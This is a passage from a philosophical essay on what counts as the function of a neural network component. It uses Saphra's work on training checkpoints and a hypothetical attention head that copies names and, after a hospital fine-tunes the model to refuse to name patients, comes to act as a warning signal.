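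Her argument is strongest for claims about training itself. She and her colleagues had trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters. They suspected that training had trapped the models in different regions, but one cluster might have consisted of slower models that would eventually join the other. The finished models alone couldn't distinguish these possibilities. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved to the better one.

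Identical weights have identical effects whatever their history, as with the network that matched by chance. So if "this head copies names" describes what the head does now, no discovery about its training can make it true or false. Saphra accepts that researchers can make some simple claims from the finished model alone, such as that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. She jokes that even ancient people could see that eyes see, hearts pump and brains are refrigerators. The mistake about brains shows that present effects can badly mislead us, but scientists could correct it by studying living brains.

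Training history can still be good evidence about a component's present use. Saphra discusses the finding that some language models give similar representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. The models might be using grammar, or they might have learned that certain words, such as "football" and "match", often occur together. Early checkpoints help distinguish these explanations, because models learn short, local patterns first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar phrases. In principle, a researcher could also test the finished model on grammatical sentences with unusual combinations of words. The training history makes one explanation more likely, but whether that explanation is true depends on what the finished model does.

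Saphra is right that such tests can mislead by putting a model in conditions that never normally occur. For an attention pattern that looks like a vestige, researchers need evidence from both ablation and training history. Ablation can suggest that the pattern makes no difference now, provided that researchers also check whether other components compensate for its removal. Only from the training history can they tell whether the pattern was once useful, which would make it a vestige, or is a by-product that never had a use.

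### One head before, during and after fine-tuning

Suppose pretraining builds a head that copies names. A hospital then fine-tunes the model never to name its patients. Fine-tuning changes the later layers so that they produce a refusal when a strong signal from the head indicates that the model is about to give a name. The table gives the head's function at each stage, assuming that fine-tuning can change the head's weights.

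| Stage | Causal role | Typicality | Recent selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Copying, relative to predicting text | Copying, if similar heads typically help in this way | Copying |
| During fine-tuning | Copying, and also warning once later layers use the signal | Copying, and also warning if that is how similar heads typically help with refusals | Copying, and also warning once training keeps the head's weights partly for that effect |
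| After fine-tuning | Warning, relative to refusing, and copying wherever the model still relies on it | The same two functions, each relative to its own goal | Warning, and also copying until it has been useless for long enough |

On Cummins's account, the head can gain a function without changing, as the untrained heads did. On Rubner's account, warning can't be a typical contribution until some head contributes in that way. If the hospital's model is the first of its kind, the head is the only member of its reference class, so warning becomes one of its functions as soon as it helps. But if a hundred hospitals fine-tune their own models and most of the heads that help with refusals do so by some means other than warning, warning isn't a function of heads of that type.

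On the recent-selection account, a component can take a long time to lose its old function. Suppose fine-tuning lasts 2,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Weight decay then removes only 0.2% of each weight. So even if the model never names anyone again, copying remains a function of the head on Griffiths's measure, unless other updates would disrupt a useless copying mechanism much faster than weight decay would.

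The versions of the selection-history account disagree about the head's function if the hospital freezes the head's weights and trains only the later layers. Gould and Vrba would presumably call the frozen head an exaptation, like the heron's wing, with warning as its effect. On Griffiths's measure, copying is still its function, because frozen weights can't decay, so "recent" selection includes pretraining. On Schwartz's account, the head may have no function. Pretraining selected it for copying, but copying no longer helps if the model now always refuses to give names. Warning helps, but no training selected the head for it.

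Griffiths might also count warning as a function. He thinks a hermit crab's shell has the function of protecting the crab, because he treats having the shell as a trait of the crab, and that trait can explain why crabs with shells survived. By similar reasoning, the frozen head could have the function of warning the later layers, because training shaped those layers to use its signal.

This choice matters if the head breaks. Suppose a disk error weakens its signal and the model starts naming patients. An engineer would say the head is faulty. If fine-tuning had kept the head's weights because the warning helped, a selection theorist could agree that the head is failing to perform its function of warning. If the hospital had frozen the head, the theorist could say this only by treating it like the crab's shell. Otherwise, she would have to say that the head has stopped giving a useful warning,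 but that giving it was never the head's function.
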